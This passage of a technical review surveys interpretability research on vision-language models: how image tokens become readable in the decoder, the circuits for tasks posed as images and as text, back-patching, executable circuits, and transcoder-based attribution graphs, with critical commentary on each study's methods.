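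Words appear late partly because of the logit lens. Krojer and colleagues could interpret most image tokens from the first layer onwards with their own method. Image tokens entering the decoder already resembled its middle-layer representations of text, often those at layer 8 or 16, and they changed little after that.

The timing also makes it unlikely that visual information reaches the question tokens only after these words appear. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, most of that information had reached the question tokens by a little after layer 10 of 40, well before the depth at which Neo and colleagues found object names easiest to read.

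A readable word may also have no effect on the answer. Neo and colleagues found numbers, possibly object counts, at background tokens in a picture of apples. Replacing those tokens didn't change the model's description of the picture, and the logit lens still showed the numbers afterwards. Krojer and colleagues have not yet tested whether the words their method finds affect what a model does.

### Where text in the image enters the decoder

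Printed words are a special case because the model has to read them from pixels, though it could also have received them as text. In an example from Krojer and colleagues, the image token over the printed word "couch" matched "couch" in their collection of text. The logit lens instead gave "es" or "potato", which are plausible continuations of "couch".

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, looked for the depth at which the decoder depends most on text in the image. They took photographs containing signs, labels and screens, and made copies with the text painted over. At each layer, they subtracted the copy's residual stream from the original's. Principal component analysis of 315 pairs gave the directions along which these differences varied most. In layer 17 of Qwen3-VL-4B, one direction accounted for 72.9% of the variation.

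To test whether the model uses these directions, they removed the first N of them from the residual stream:

h′ = h − Σ (h · pᵢ) pᵢ

pᵢ is the i-th direction, with length 1, and the sum runs from 1 to N. They then measured how much worse the model read text. As a control, they painted over random boxes that contained no text, and removing the resulting directions lowered performance by only 0.1 percentage points.

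On the original photographs, the largest drop for Qwen3-VL-4B was 69.6 percentage points, halfway through the decoder. For Phi-4, a multimodal model from Microsoft, it was 44.3 points, a quarter of the way through. For InternVL3.5-4B, it was 75.3 points, at layer 2 of 36.

Steinberg and Gal attribute the difference to how the models join vision and language. Phi-4 and InternVL3.5 insert all the visual information at the decoder's input. Qwen3-VL uses a design called DeepStack, which takes vectors from three depths of the image encoder and adds them at the first three decoder layers. They hypothesize that Qwen3-VL handles text later because its early layers are taken up with combining these vectors, while the other two models have to handle text immediately.

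They also applied the directions from the photographs to two other tests, OCRBench (mixed kinds of text) and InfoVQA (infographics). The directions still impaired reading, but the most sensitive depth moved:

| Model | Photographs | OCRBench | InfoVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 50% | 83% | 11% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Phi-4 | 25% | 3% | 31% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 6% | 6% | 49% |

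The depth of the peak varies more between tests of Qwen3-VL-4B than between the three 4-billion-parameter-class designs on photographs. The 2-billion-parameter version also uses DeepStack, but its peak is near the end. Qwen3-VL-8B matches the 4B model, with a peak at layer 17 of 36 on photographs. The way a model joins vision and language may influence where it handles text, but this comparison can't isolate that cause because the three model families also differ in their training and language models.

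The early peak in InternVL3.5 is also doubtful because removing one direction at layer 2 lowered the model's score on a spatial test from 69.2% to 25.0%, as well as its reading score. Some of the loss in reading therefore probably reflects general damage to vision. Steinberg and Gal conclude that text and other visual information are tightly coupled at this depth. But when they removed five directions in each of layers 19 to 22, the reading score fell by 73.2 points, while scores on counting, spatial and general visual questions fell by less than 4. InternVL3.5 therefore also depends on much later layers to read text, where text is easier to separate from other visual information.

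Steinberg and Gal removed the directions at both image and text positions. Their results therefore can't show whether, at the most sensitive layer, information about the words is still in the image tokens or has already moved to the question tokens. Stopping the question tokens from attending to the image tokens that cover a sign, one window of layers at a time, would help distinguish these two cases.

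## Circuits for the same task in pictures and in words

Vision-language models usually do better on a task in words than on the same task in pictures. Gemma-3-12B, for example, counts objects correctly 89.3% of the time when they are words in a list, but only 73.4% when they appear in an image. Tracing the route from the image to the answer can't explain this gap by itself, because it shows where information travels but not which heads and neurons process it. Nikankin and colleagues therefore searched for the circuits behind the word and picture versions of five tasks and compared the two sets of circuits.

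### Scoring millions of components at once

Activation patching could find a circuit by testing every component in turn, but each test needs its own run of the model. Nikankin and colleagues count each attention head and each MLP neuron as a separate component at every token position. Even the smaller Gemma-3-4B has 10,240 MLP neurons in each of its 34 layers, so the neurons at the 256 image tokens alone make up about 89 million components.

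Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these patches at once. Nanda explains in *Attribution Patching* that it takes only two forward runs, one on each input, and one backward pass. The backward pass computes a gradient for every component, the change in the logit difference per unit change in that component's activation. Multiplying the gradient by the change a patch would cause in the activation gives the estimated effect. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on an image of two bananas and 1 on an image of three, and its gradient on the two-banana image is 0.2. Patching in the value from the three-banana image would change the activation by −4, so the estimated effect on the logit difference is −0.8.

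This estimate assumes that the effect grows in a straight line, and it fails for a neuron whose influence has levelled off. Such a neuron has a gradient near zero even if removing it would change the answer. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reduces the problem with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Nikankin and colleagues use five points:

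score(u) = | (a′ᵤ − aᵤ) × (gᵤ,₁ + gᵤ,₂ + gᵤ,₃ + gᵤ,₄ + gᵤ,₅) / 5 |

Here aᵤ is the activation of component u on the original prompt, and a′ᵤ is its activation on a counterfactual prompt, which has a different answer. The gradient gᵤ,ᵢ comes from a run in which the input vectors lie i/5 of the way from the counterfactual prompt to the original. If the five gradients are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, their average is 0.24 and the neuron in the example scores 0.96. Using only the gradient at the original prompt would give it a score of 0. Because the formula takes the absolute value, components that work against the right answer can also score highly.

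The researchers average these scores over three quarters of the prompts for a task, rank the components and keep a top fraction as a candidate circuit. They test it on the remaining prompts by replacing every component outside the circuit with its value on a counterfactual prompt. The result is the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (LD circuit − LD ablated) / (LD full − LD ablated)

LD full is the logit difference of the intact model, LD circuit is the difference when only the circuit keeps its original values, and LD ablated is the difference when no part of the model does. A faithfulness of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the logit difference lost to ablation, and 1 means that it recovers all of it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the same ratio.

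Suppose the image shows two bananas, the counterfactual image shows three, and the logit difference is the score for "two" minus the score for "three". The full model's logit difference is +5. Replacing every component has the same effect as giving the model the counterfactual image, and the difference becomes −4. If the circuit alone reaches +3.5, its faithfulness is (3.5 + 4) / (5 + 4), or about 0.83. Faithfulness is different from the share of questions the circuit gets right, since a circuit that reached only +0.5 would still answer "two" but have a faithfulness of 0.5.

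Nikankin and colleagues repeat the test for circuits of different sizes and select the smallest one with a faithfulness above 80%. The threshold is a convention, and the score depends on choices such as the replacement values. As in other patching experiments, the method doesn't detect components that respond the same way to both prompts. These components keep working during the test, so the circuit couldn't run without the rest of the model.

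### Five tasks in two formats

Each task gives the model either an image or text, followed by nearly the same question. For counting, the text is a list such as "book tree book cup cup ball tree", and the images come from an image generator. The researchers checked these images by hand because generators often draw the wrong number of objects. Sums appear as text or as an image of black digits on a white background. For the position task, the model gets either a drawn scene with four coloured objects or a sentence that lists their colours from left to right.

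Each question about facts identifies a person or landmark by name or by photograph. The researchers excluded photographs that revealed the answer, such as one of a basketball player holding a ball. For questions about mood, they wrote scene descriptions with ChatGPT and generated images from them. The table shows the accuracy of the three models they studied, with text first and images second.

| Task | Qwen2-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B | Gemma-3-12B |
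|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 79% / 71% | 49% / 66% | 89% / 73% |
| Sums | 99% / 68% | 26% / 23% | 99% / 88% |
| Colour by position | 87% / 74% | 77% / 81% | 76% / 46% |
| Facts | 74% / 68% | 83% / 45% | 81% / 67% |
| Mood | 97% / 93% | 98% / 70% | 99% / 93% |

The models do better on text than on images in 13 of the 15 comparisons. Both exceptions come from Mistral's Pixtral, which counts and locates objects better in images.

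The search found a circuit above the 80% threshold in every case. The text circuits contain between 1% and 20% of the model's components, and the image circuits between 3% and 20%. On average, the image circuits are more than twice as large. Nikankin and colleagues expected this because an image takes up more tokens and they count a head separately at each token.

### How much the circuits overlap

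The researchers compare two circuits by dividing the number of components in both by the number in either. They then correct for chance, because two large circuits would share some components even if chosen at random. Suppose a model has 1,000 components and each circuit contains 100, with 30 in both. The raw overlap is 30/170, or about 0.18. Random circuits of that size would share about 10 components, for an overlap of 0.05. Rescaling so that chance overlap is 0 and identical circuits score 1 gives 0.13.

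By this corrected measure, the circuits for the image and text versions of a task overlap by 18% on average. The figure varies a good deal between parts of the prompt:

- At the data tokens, which hold the image or the text that replaces it, the overlap is close to zero. Image and text tokens don't line up, so here the researchers ignored position and compared only which heads and neurons the circuits use.
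- At the question tokens it is 12%, even though the words are almost identical in both versions.
- At the last token it is 38%.

The low figure for the question tokens is surprising. The model processes "How many bananas are there?" with largely different components depending on whether the question follows an image or a list, even though the wording is the same.

An overlap figure also depends on what counts as a component. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six tasks in text-only models. Circuits built from heads and whole MLP layers had an average overlap of 0.56 between different tasks when the researchers used integrated gradients, while circuits built from single neurons overlapped only for closely related tasks. Nikankin and colleagues compute the overlap separately for heads and single neurons and average the two, so they would probably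 have found more than 18% overlap if they had used whole MLP layers. The differences between parts of the prompt are more informative than the overall number, since the figures for all three parts are based on the same kinds of component.

*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides similar evidence using a different method. It masked attention heads one after another to find which ones the model needed for counting. In 73.58% of 6,400 examples, none of the heads needed to count objects in an image were also needed to count in text.

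*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) seems to find the opposite. When the researchers gave reasoning problems to the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B and to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a text-only relative, 74.5% of the neurons active in either model were active in both. But this compares two models rather than pictures and words in one model, and an active neuron doesn't necessarily affect the answer. A model could share most of its active neurons with its relative and still use different ones to count bananas in a picture and the word "banana" in text.

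### Swapping parts of the circuits

Two circuits can do the same job without sharing any components. To test for this, Nikankin and colleagues split each circuit into its parts at the data tokens, the question tokens and the last token, and swapped one part at a time. For counting in words, for example, they kept the text circuit's components at the list and the last token but used the image circuit's components at the question tokens. They replaced everything else with counterfactual values as before and measured faithfulness on the text prompts. They also ran the reverse test, putting part of the text circuit into the image circuit.

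Exchanging either the question part or the last-token part had little effect on faithfulness. The components that process the question after an image can therefore also process it after a list, although the model mostly uses other components in that case. This suggests that the model has more than one set of components that can do the same work.

Exchanging the data part reduced faithfulness to the level of randomly chosen components, even though the researchers let each exchanged component act at every data token. The heads and neurons that extract the relevant information from a picture of fruit evidently don't do the same for a list of fruit. The two versions of a task thus differ mainly in how the model processes the data, so Nikankin and colleagues looked there for the cause of the accuracy gap.

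### Moving late states back to early layers

They measured how similar the image tokens are to the tokens of the matching text. At each layer, they took each image token's highest cosine similarity to any text token, then averaged these values over the image. The similarity rises slowly and is high only in later layers, after the model has already moved the image information to the question tokens. They hypothesise that the image tokens reach a useful form too late.

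Back-patching tests this hypothesis without training. The model processes the image and question once, and the experimenters record the states of all image tokens at a late layer. They then run the same prompt again, overwrite the image tokens at an earlier layer with the recorded states, and let the model continue. This lets the question tokens use the late-layer image states from that earlier layer onward. For counting in Gemma-3-12B, copying states from around layer 36 to around layer 5 worked best.

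Accuracy on images rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the gap with accuracy on text. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, the gains were 3.2 points for Qwen2-VL-7B, 4.0 for Pixtral-12B and 4.6 for Gemma-3-12B.

The gains varied widely around the average. Pixtral's accuracy on the mood task rose by 17.8 points, about a quarter of the total gain over all 15 combinations of model and task. On questions about facts, no model gained more than 2.4 points. Nikankin and colleagues also report results for the best pair of layers for each model and task, and choosing the best of many settings tends to exaggerate gains.

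Back-patching also gives the image tokens extra computation, since they pass through some layers twice. As a control, the researchers back-patched the text versions, where extra computation is the only possible benefit. In about 79% of settings, the text versions gained less than the image versions. This supports their explanation, but the control is weak for several tasks because the text versions had hardly any room to improve. Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B already get 99% of typed sums right, and all three models score at least 97% on mood in text.

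Repeating back-patching after the first round lowered accuracy in all but one combination of model and task, although one might expect more rounds to help if late states are better. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the states drift further from anything the early layers processed in training.

### What late alignment does not explain

About two thirds of the gap remains, and questions about facts hardly benefit. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the second result. When a text-only model answers a question about the Perito Moreno Glacier, its early MLP layers retrieve facts about the glacier at the tokens of its name. If a vision-language model recognises the glacier only in its middle layers, the recognition comes too late for those early layers to use it.

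Venhoff and colleagues asked 14 models about pictured people, places and things, and discarded every question where the model could not name the pictured entity. On the remaining questions, 11 models were less accurate than when the text named the entity. For example, LLaVA-1.5-7B got 19% right, while the language model it is built on got 30%. Attribution patching suggested that three LLaVA models do not use their early layers for pictured entities, whereas Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B use the same two sites for images and names. The patching scores come from adding noise to the image tokens, which can mislead, but results from linear probes were consistent with them. The probes identified the pictured object poorly in the early layers of the LLaVA models and well in every layer of the other two.

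For a causal test, the researchers took questions that a LLaVA model had got wrong and its underlying language model had got right. They copied the outputs of the language model's early MLP layers, computed from the name, into the LLaVA model. This recovered 35% of the answers when they chose the position with a gradient-based score and 16% when they chose it at random. Back-patching the image tokens recovered only 13%, although it used fixed layers rather than the best ones from a search. These models lack the processing that early MLP layers apply to a recognised name, and back-patching doesn't fully supply it.

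This account doesn't fit Gemma-3-12B, which had no gap in Venhoff and colleagues' test (40% with both images and names) but a 14-point gap in Nikankin and colleagues'. The results probably differ because Nikankin and colleagues don't describe excluding people and landmarks that Gemma failed to recognize, so their image score includes those cases too. Gemma's problem with facts may therefore come mostly from failing to recognize what is in the image.

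Nikankin and colleagues measure similarity between image and text tokens at the same layer, but Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens enter the decoder resembling text tokens from its middle layers. Similarity in the early layers could therefore be low even if the image tokens already carry the right meaning, so the delay may partly be due to comparing mismatched layers.

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, go further and argue that image tokens hardly need processing in the decoder. In PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 decoder layers, they copied the image tokens' states from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17, and the output barely changed. Doing the same with text tokens changed it drastically. They conclude that the early layers mainly process text because the image tokens arrive with their meaning already formed. But the result would look the same if the model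 had stopped using the image tokens before layer 15, since overwriting them after that couldn't affect the answer. The result therefore doesn't rule out that the image tokens' representations improve over the layers, as the gains from back-patching suggest.

### Circuits that run on their own

Counterfactual ablation takes its replacement values from a run of the full model on another prompt. In *Executable Decision Circuits of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2026) instead use mean ablation, which replaces the removed components with averages from a small set of training images. The circuits they extract therefore work without computing the rest of the decoder.

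They turn every question into a multiple-choice question and take the option letter with the highest probability as the model's decision. They also sort the tokens by role, such as image, question (including the options), fixed instruction and last token, and compute separate averages for each role. A gate m for each component and role controls what the component adds:

output = m × (actual value) + (1 − m) × (average value)

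With m = 1 the component works normally, and with m = 0 it contributes only its average output. Each attention head has a separate gate for each role, so a circuit can keep a head for the question tokens and drop it for the image tokens. MLP layers also have a gate for each role, but the choice of neurons within a layer is the same for all roles. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. The gates can take values between 0 and 1 during training, and the researchers round them to 0 or 1 afterwards.

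Training removes as many components as possible while keeping the circuit's answers close to the full model's. Shijo and colleagues measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the circuit and the full model assign the same probabilities to the options. If the full model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the circuit gives it 0.6, the divergence is about 0.23. They allow an average divergence of 0.15 or 0.25, so individual answers can deviate by more.

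A circuit could match the full model on ordinary examples without depending on the image in the same way, for instance by relying on the wording of the questions. The researchers therefore also train it on prompts where they replace some or all of the image tokens with those of another picture or with an average, and the circuit has to match how the full model's answer changes. On GQA, a set of questions about photographs, leaving out these swaps raised the Qwen3-VL-8B circuit's divergence from the full model on swapped images from 0.354 to 0.558. Doubling the ordinary training data without adding swaps reduced it only to 0.512.

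The experiments cover three Qwen3-VL models, Gemma-3-4B and InternVL3-8B, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Besides GQA, the tasks come from POPE (whether an object is in the picture), AI2D (school science diagrams) and MME (a mixture of yes-or-no questions). At the looser tolerance of 0.25, the circuits keep 4.1% to 42.2% of the decoder's arithmetic when the model answers 16 questions about each image. Circuits for POPE keep the least, at most 13.6%, while those for AI2D keep at least 32.8%. At the tighter tolerance of 0.15, the range is 6.4% to 71.2%.

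At the looser tolerance, the circuits choose the same option as the full model in 83% to 94% of cases. Their accuracy is at most 5.3 percentage points lower, and in a few cases slightly higher. The POPE circuit of Qwen3-VL-8B is half a percentage point more accurate than the full model but disagrees with it on 6.3% of questions, because it corrects some of the model's errors and introduces others.

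In all of these circuits, the heads kept for the question tokens are in earlier layers, on average, than those kept for the last token. After the researchers also removed unneeded connections between roles, mostly the question-mediated route remained. Salazar and colleagues found that listing the options can favour this route, so circuits for open questions might look different.

For GQA and POPE, the circuit of Qwen3-VL-2B keeps no attention heads at the image tokens. The image tokens can still supply information to the question tokens, but they no longer exchange information with each other. For the diagrams in AI2D, the circuit keeps attention heads at the image tokens in the middle layers, possibly because the model has to relate labels, arrows and parts to one another.

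### Enough to reproduce a decision

The search favors small circuits, so if the full model reaches an answer in two ways, the search can drop one of them. The remaining circuit gives the same answers but leaves out part of what the model does. Shijo and colleagues tested for this by making the same changes inside the full model and the circuit. The table shows how many decisions each change altered in Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-8B, as a range over the four tasks.

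| Change | Full model | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Question tokens can't read the image (middle layers) | 23–32% | 23–48% |
| Last token can't read the question (late layers) | 7–41% | 33–72% |
| Last token can't read the image (all layers) | 0–3% | 0–2% |
| Averages replace all updates at the instruction tokens | 7–19% | 0% |

The zero in the last row occurs because the circuits had already replaced everything at the instruction tokens with averages. The full model does use those tokens, and losing them changes up to 19% of its decisions. The circuits work without them because training selected other components that together produce nearly the same answers.

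In the second row, by contrast, the circuits depend more than the full model does on the last token's access to the question in late layers. Shijo and colleagues attribute this to the removal of alternative routes. Those routes are the same kind of redundancy that lets Qwen3-VL-4B name an object when its usual route is blocked.

Shijo and colleagues built circuits for Qwen3-VL-2B by ranking components by their importance in the full model, with the same averages and the same tolerance of 0.25. These circuits kept 51% to 76% of the arithmetic, compared with 5% to 36% for the learned circuits. A ranking scores components one at a time, so it can't show that a small combination would be enough. Mueller and colleagues found that attribution and learned masks were the best ways to locate circuits in their benchmark on text models, but attribution estimates what the full model's answer depends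 on, while a learned mask finds a set of components that can reproduce that answer with little computation.

More than one circuit can be sufficient for the same task. The circuit that Shijo and colleagues extracted from Qwen3-VL-8B for science diagrams also reproduces the model's decisions on POPE, with a smaller divergence (0.075) than the circuit extracted for POPE (0.132). The POPE circuit, however, fails on diagrams, where accuracy drops by 57.8 points. Both circuits are sufficient for detecting objects, so we can't use sufficiency to tell which is closer to the model's own method.

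Deciding that requires interventions on the full model, because the same intervention can affect a circuit much more. Blocking the last token from attending to the question in late layers changes 48% of the decisions made by Qwen3-VL-8B's POPE circuit, but 7% of those made by the full model.

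## Sparse features and attribution graphs

A circuit of attention heads and neurons can reproduce a model's answers but explain little if nobody knows what each neuron responds to. For example, Nikankin and colleagues' search identifies which neurons matter for counting bananas, but not which of them detect bananas or pairs. Neurons are hard to label because many seem to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often train a second network to re-express a layer's activations in "features", units that are rarely active and ideally have one meaning each.

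### Why one neuron can have several meanings

CLIP provided early evidence that some neurons respond to concepts that are easy to name. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) described neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and writing. The best-known one responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man.

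Some neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, and researchers call them polysemantic. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls a famous one in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and these directions are nearly perpendicular.

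Two neurons can illustrate superposition, although three directions in a plane can't be close to perpendicular. Give "banana" the direction (1, 0), "car" the direction (−0.5, 0.87) and "cat" the direction (−0.5, −0.87). When only one concept is present, the layer's state has a dot product of 1 with that concept's direction and −0.5 with each of the other two, so later layers can tell which concept it is. But the first neuron responds to all three concepts, and the second is positive for cars and negative for cats. If the image shows both a banana and a car, the two concepts interfere and both of their dot products fall to 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when each concept is rare.

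A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove that a network uses superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network could represent concepts as perpendicular directions that don't line up with its neurons. Each neuron would then respond to several concepts even though the network had room to keep them separate.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is designed to recover the separate directions. It multiplies a vector from the model by a learned matrix to get activations for many more features than the vector has dimensions, sets all but a few of them to zero, and uses the rest to rebuild the original vector. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer language model this way. Anthropic later scaled the method up to its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet (Transformer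 Circuits Thread).

An autoencoder describes the vector at one point in the model, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output, so it can stand in for the layer. In the version that Yang and colleagues use, the equations are:

z(x) = TopK(ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc))

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

Here x is the MLP's input, z(x) lists the feature activations, and TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction of the output. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest. Each feature has a row of W_enc, which determines what the feature responds to, and a column of W_dec, which is the vector it adds to the output when active. Training adjusts both matrices and the constants b_enc and b_dec to make the prediction as accurate as possible.

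The prediction is never perfect, so Yang and colleagues keep track of the error:

e(x) = MLP(x) − TC(x)

If two values in the MLP's output are 2.0 and −1.0, and the transcoder predicts 1.8 and −0.7, the errors are 0.2 and −0.3. The attribution graph includes these errors as separate nodes. A large contribution from an error node means the named features leave part of the computation unexplained.

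### How influences add up

An attribution graph shows how active features influence one another and the answer on a single input. To make influences easy to calculate, researchers freeze the attention weights, the factors that normalise the size of each vector, and the on-or-off state of every ReLU at their values on that input. What remains is linear, so the influence of a source s on a target t is a simple product:

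A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

a(s) is the activation of the source. The weight w(s→t) measures how much the target's input changes per unit of that activation. It combines the vector that the source adds to the residual stream, the frozen attention and normalisation on the way to the target, and the direction to which the target responds. Adding up A(s→t) over all sources gives the target's input.

Suppose that, for a photograph of two bananas, feature P responds to pairs of objects at an image token and has an activation of 4. Feature Q, at the last token, responds to the number two, and node R is the logit of the word "two". Ignoring constants and errors, the influences might be:

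- P→Q: 4 × 0.5 = 2
- P→R: 4 × 0.25 = 1
- Q→R: 2 × 1.5 = 3

P is Q's only source and gives it an activation of 2. R receives 1 from P and 3 from Q, so its value is 4. Removing Q would lower the logit by 3, but removing P would lower it by 4 because Q's activation would also fall to zero.

The weight from P to Q depends partly on attention. Suppose the full weight is 1 and an attention head at the last token puts 0.5 of its attention on the image token, which gives the 0.5 in the example. If a different question led the head to put only 0.1 of its attention there, Q would fall to 0.4. A new graph for that question would include the smaller weight, but neither graph would explain why the head put more attention on the bananas for one question than for the other.

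Attribution graphs cover one input at a time partly because the weights between features can be misleading on their own. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain that squeezing many features through a narrow residual stream can create large weights between features that are never active together. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku had found many weights that went unused across millions of tokens. Multiplying each weight by the source feature's activation removes these connections from a graph, but it also means that a graph for one photograph may not apply to another.

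### Tracing Gemma-3-4B

Yang and colleagues trained a transcoder for each of Gemma-3-4B's 34 MLP layers. They used 144,000 text passages, 144,000 captioned images from ImageNet, and 72,000 images with questions and answers from the Cauldron collection. Training took about 60 hours on eight GPUs. Each transcoder has about 164,000 features, 64 for each of the residual stream's 2,560 dimensions, and at most 48 are active at any one token.

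The paper measures reconstruction quality by the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared error divided by the variance of the MLP's output. A perfect reconstruction would score 0, and a transcoder that always predicted the average would score 1. The paper plots this measure during training but doesn't state final values, so it's hard to judge how much of each layer the features capture.

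Transcoders trained on text and images had a lower error in every layer than ones trained only on text, with the largest gap in the middle layers. Yang and colleagues see this as a sign that the middle layers combine visual and verbal information. However, they tested each transcoder on the kind of data it was trained on, so image data may simply be easier to reconstruct. The early layers are harder to study because many of their features rarely activate, and because the researchers lack a reliable way to identify features for colours and simple patterns, although they believe such features exist.

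The researchers interpret a feature by looking at the examples that activate it most strongly. For image tokens, they also use heat maps of attention inside the image encoder, though these sometimes miss a relevant region. They supplement the general data with 20 to 100 pictures related to the image they are tracing. For example, adding 30 pictures of sea otters made the features in a sea otter graph easier to name. Such pictures can be used to confirm that a feature responds to sea otters, but not to find out what else activates it.

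Removing weak connections usually leaves a graph with fewer than 2,000 features. People then group features that seem to do similar things and add up the influences between groups. The resulting circuit is much easier to read, but it depends on their judgement about which features belong together.

**Adding numbers in an image.** When the model was shown a picture of an unfinished sum such as 1 + 2, features for the result, 3, were active in its middle layers. One of these features also responded to the area around 3 on a chart axis, and another to groups of three objects. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model does part of the calculation in visual form. But in their appendix they also describe features for mathematical operations in the middle and upper layers, and propose that the addition happens there, in the same form as for text.

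A feature for 3 could be part of the calculation or only represent its result, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't easily tell which. It would help to replace the features for 2 with features for 4 and check whether the model's answer changes to 5.

Given an image of a hand with six fingers and the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is", the model output 5. The graph contained a path from the image tokens through a visual feature for hands and features for the number five to the answer. The model apparently recognised a hand and output the usual number of fingers instead of counting them.

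The cause is less certain. The main text says that features for "6" are suppressed to the level of unrelated numbers, but the appendix reports that no feature for the number six or for six objects was found in the graph, and that the logit for 6 was no higher than for 7 or 1. The image encoder may never have represented the sixth finger clearly, or the decoder may have ignored it. The transcoders might also have failed to learn a feature for six objects, or the step that removes weak connections might have deleted it. Probing the image tokens for the number of fingers would help distinguish these explanations.

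For a picture of Mars, the graph runs from a general feature for planets to more specific ones, and ends in a feature that responds to both the appearance of Mars and its name. Features for planets also activate features for rockets and space shuttles, even though the picture shows neither. A picture of a sea otter similarly activates a feature for sea lions. Yang and colleagues conclude that the decoder represents visual similarity and association separately from words, and that features combining the two appear mainly from about layer 20 on.

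These two planets also provide the clearest causal test. Feature steering sets a feature to a chosen value v by changing the residual stream h:

h ← h + (v − z) d

z is the feature's current activation and d is the vector it adds. If z is 3, setting v to 0 removes the feature by subtracting 3d. Circuit patching does this for a group of features, using activations from another circuit. The researchers gave the model the prompt "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars, suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers, and activated features they had found in the circuit for Earth. Later features and the final output then changed to ones related to Earth.

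This result is stronger evidence than a graph alone because it shows that changing the features changes the answer. But Yang and colleagues ran their interventions on a copy of Gemma in which transcoders replaced the MLP layers, so the original model might respond differently. They also judged the results by inspecting the output and give no success rate over many pairs of images, so it is unclear how often the method works. One successful swap also can't rule out that activating the same number of unrelated features would have disrupted the answer too.

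Explaining the frozen attention weights would require features for queries and keys too. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) tries this on GPT-2, a text-only model. One transcoder represents each token's query with typically 10 to 20 features, and another does the same for its key. The dot product of a reconstructed query and a reconstructed key gives the attention score between their tokens. Applied to a vision-language model, this method might show, for example, that "bananas" in the question attends to an image token because of a shared banana feature.

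### Changing two sets of features at once

Features are most useful as components if changing one doesn't affect the others and the effects of several changes add up. Yang and colleagues' Mars experiment changed many features together, but Zhou (2026) tested combinations more directly in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*.

Zhou drew coloured shapes on a grid and asked Qwen3-VL-8B seven types of question about them, such as how many triangles there were or which colour would complete a pattern. Linear probes on the average of all token vectors identified the question type most accurately (99.37%) at layer 21 of 36. Zhou interprets this as the layer where visual reasoning is easiest to separate. But the question types also differ in their wording, and the average includes the question tokens, so the probe could have succeeded without using the image.

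At this layer, Zhou trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features, of which 32 could be active at once. The "pattern" features were more active on a chosen task than on others. The "global" features were more active when the model answered reasoning questions than when it wrote plain captions. Zhou changed these features only at the image tokens. The table shows the change in Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy in percentage points. Each row covers 1,500 test questions.

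| Questions | Pattern set | Both sets |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn shapes | +0.2 | −2.3 |
| NLVR2 (statements about pairs of images) | +2.5 | −6.3 |
| VSR (relations between objects) | +1.4 | −4.5 |
| SNLI-VE (whether an image supports a sentence) | −0.3 | −3.2 |
| CLEVR (computer-generated scenes) | +1.5 | −2.7 |

Doubling the pattern set usually helped a little, while changing both sets lowered accuracy on every test. Three other models also did worse on the drawn shapes with both sets changed. Phi-4 and Gemma-3n gained about 0.6 points from doubling the pattern set, but InternVL3.5-8B lost 1.3. Zhou concludes that features don't combine independently, because the two sets interfere with each other.

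The experiment may not have strengthened both sets, however. Zhou gives this formula for an intervention:

h′ = h + Σ (λ − 1) z f

z is a feature's activation, f is its direction, and the sum runs over the chosen features. Setting λ to 2 doubles each feature, and setting it to 0 removes it. Zhou used λ = 2 for the pattern set and λ = 0.5 for the combined set, so that both interventions would change the residual stream by the same amount. By this formula, the combined intervention halved the features. Removing them completely changed 77% of the model's answers, so halving them could lower accuracy even if the sets didn't interfere at all.

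The formula may not match the experiment, either. With λ = 1, it leaves the model unchanged, but Zhou reports that a scale of 1 at layer 10 lowered accuracy by 16 points, possibly because the intervention also introduced the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

The evidence for the proposed mechanism is also incomplete. Zhou found that the average vectors of the two sets point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.33, and argues that they cancel and leave mostly noise. But if the two vectors have the same length, their sum is still about 1.16 times as long as either. The paper's tables also give no result for intervening on the global set alone, so that set might have caused the whole loss. When Zhou randomly shuffled features between the sets, the combined intervention lowered the score on the drawn shapes by 0.7 points instead of 1.7 and changed just as many answers.

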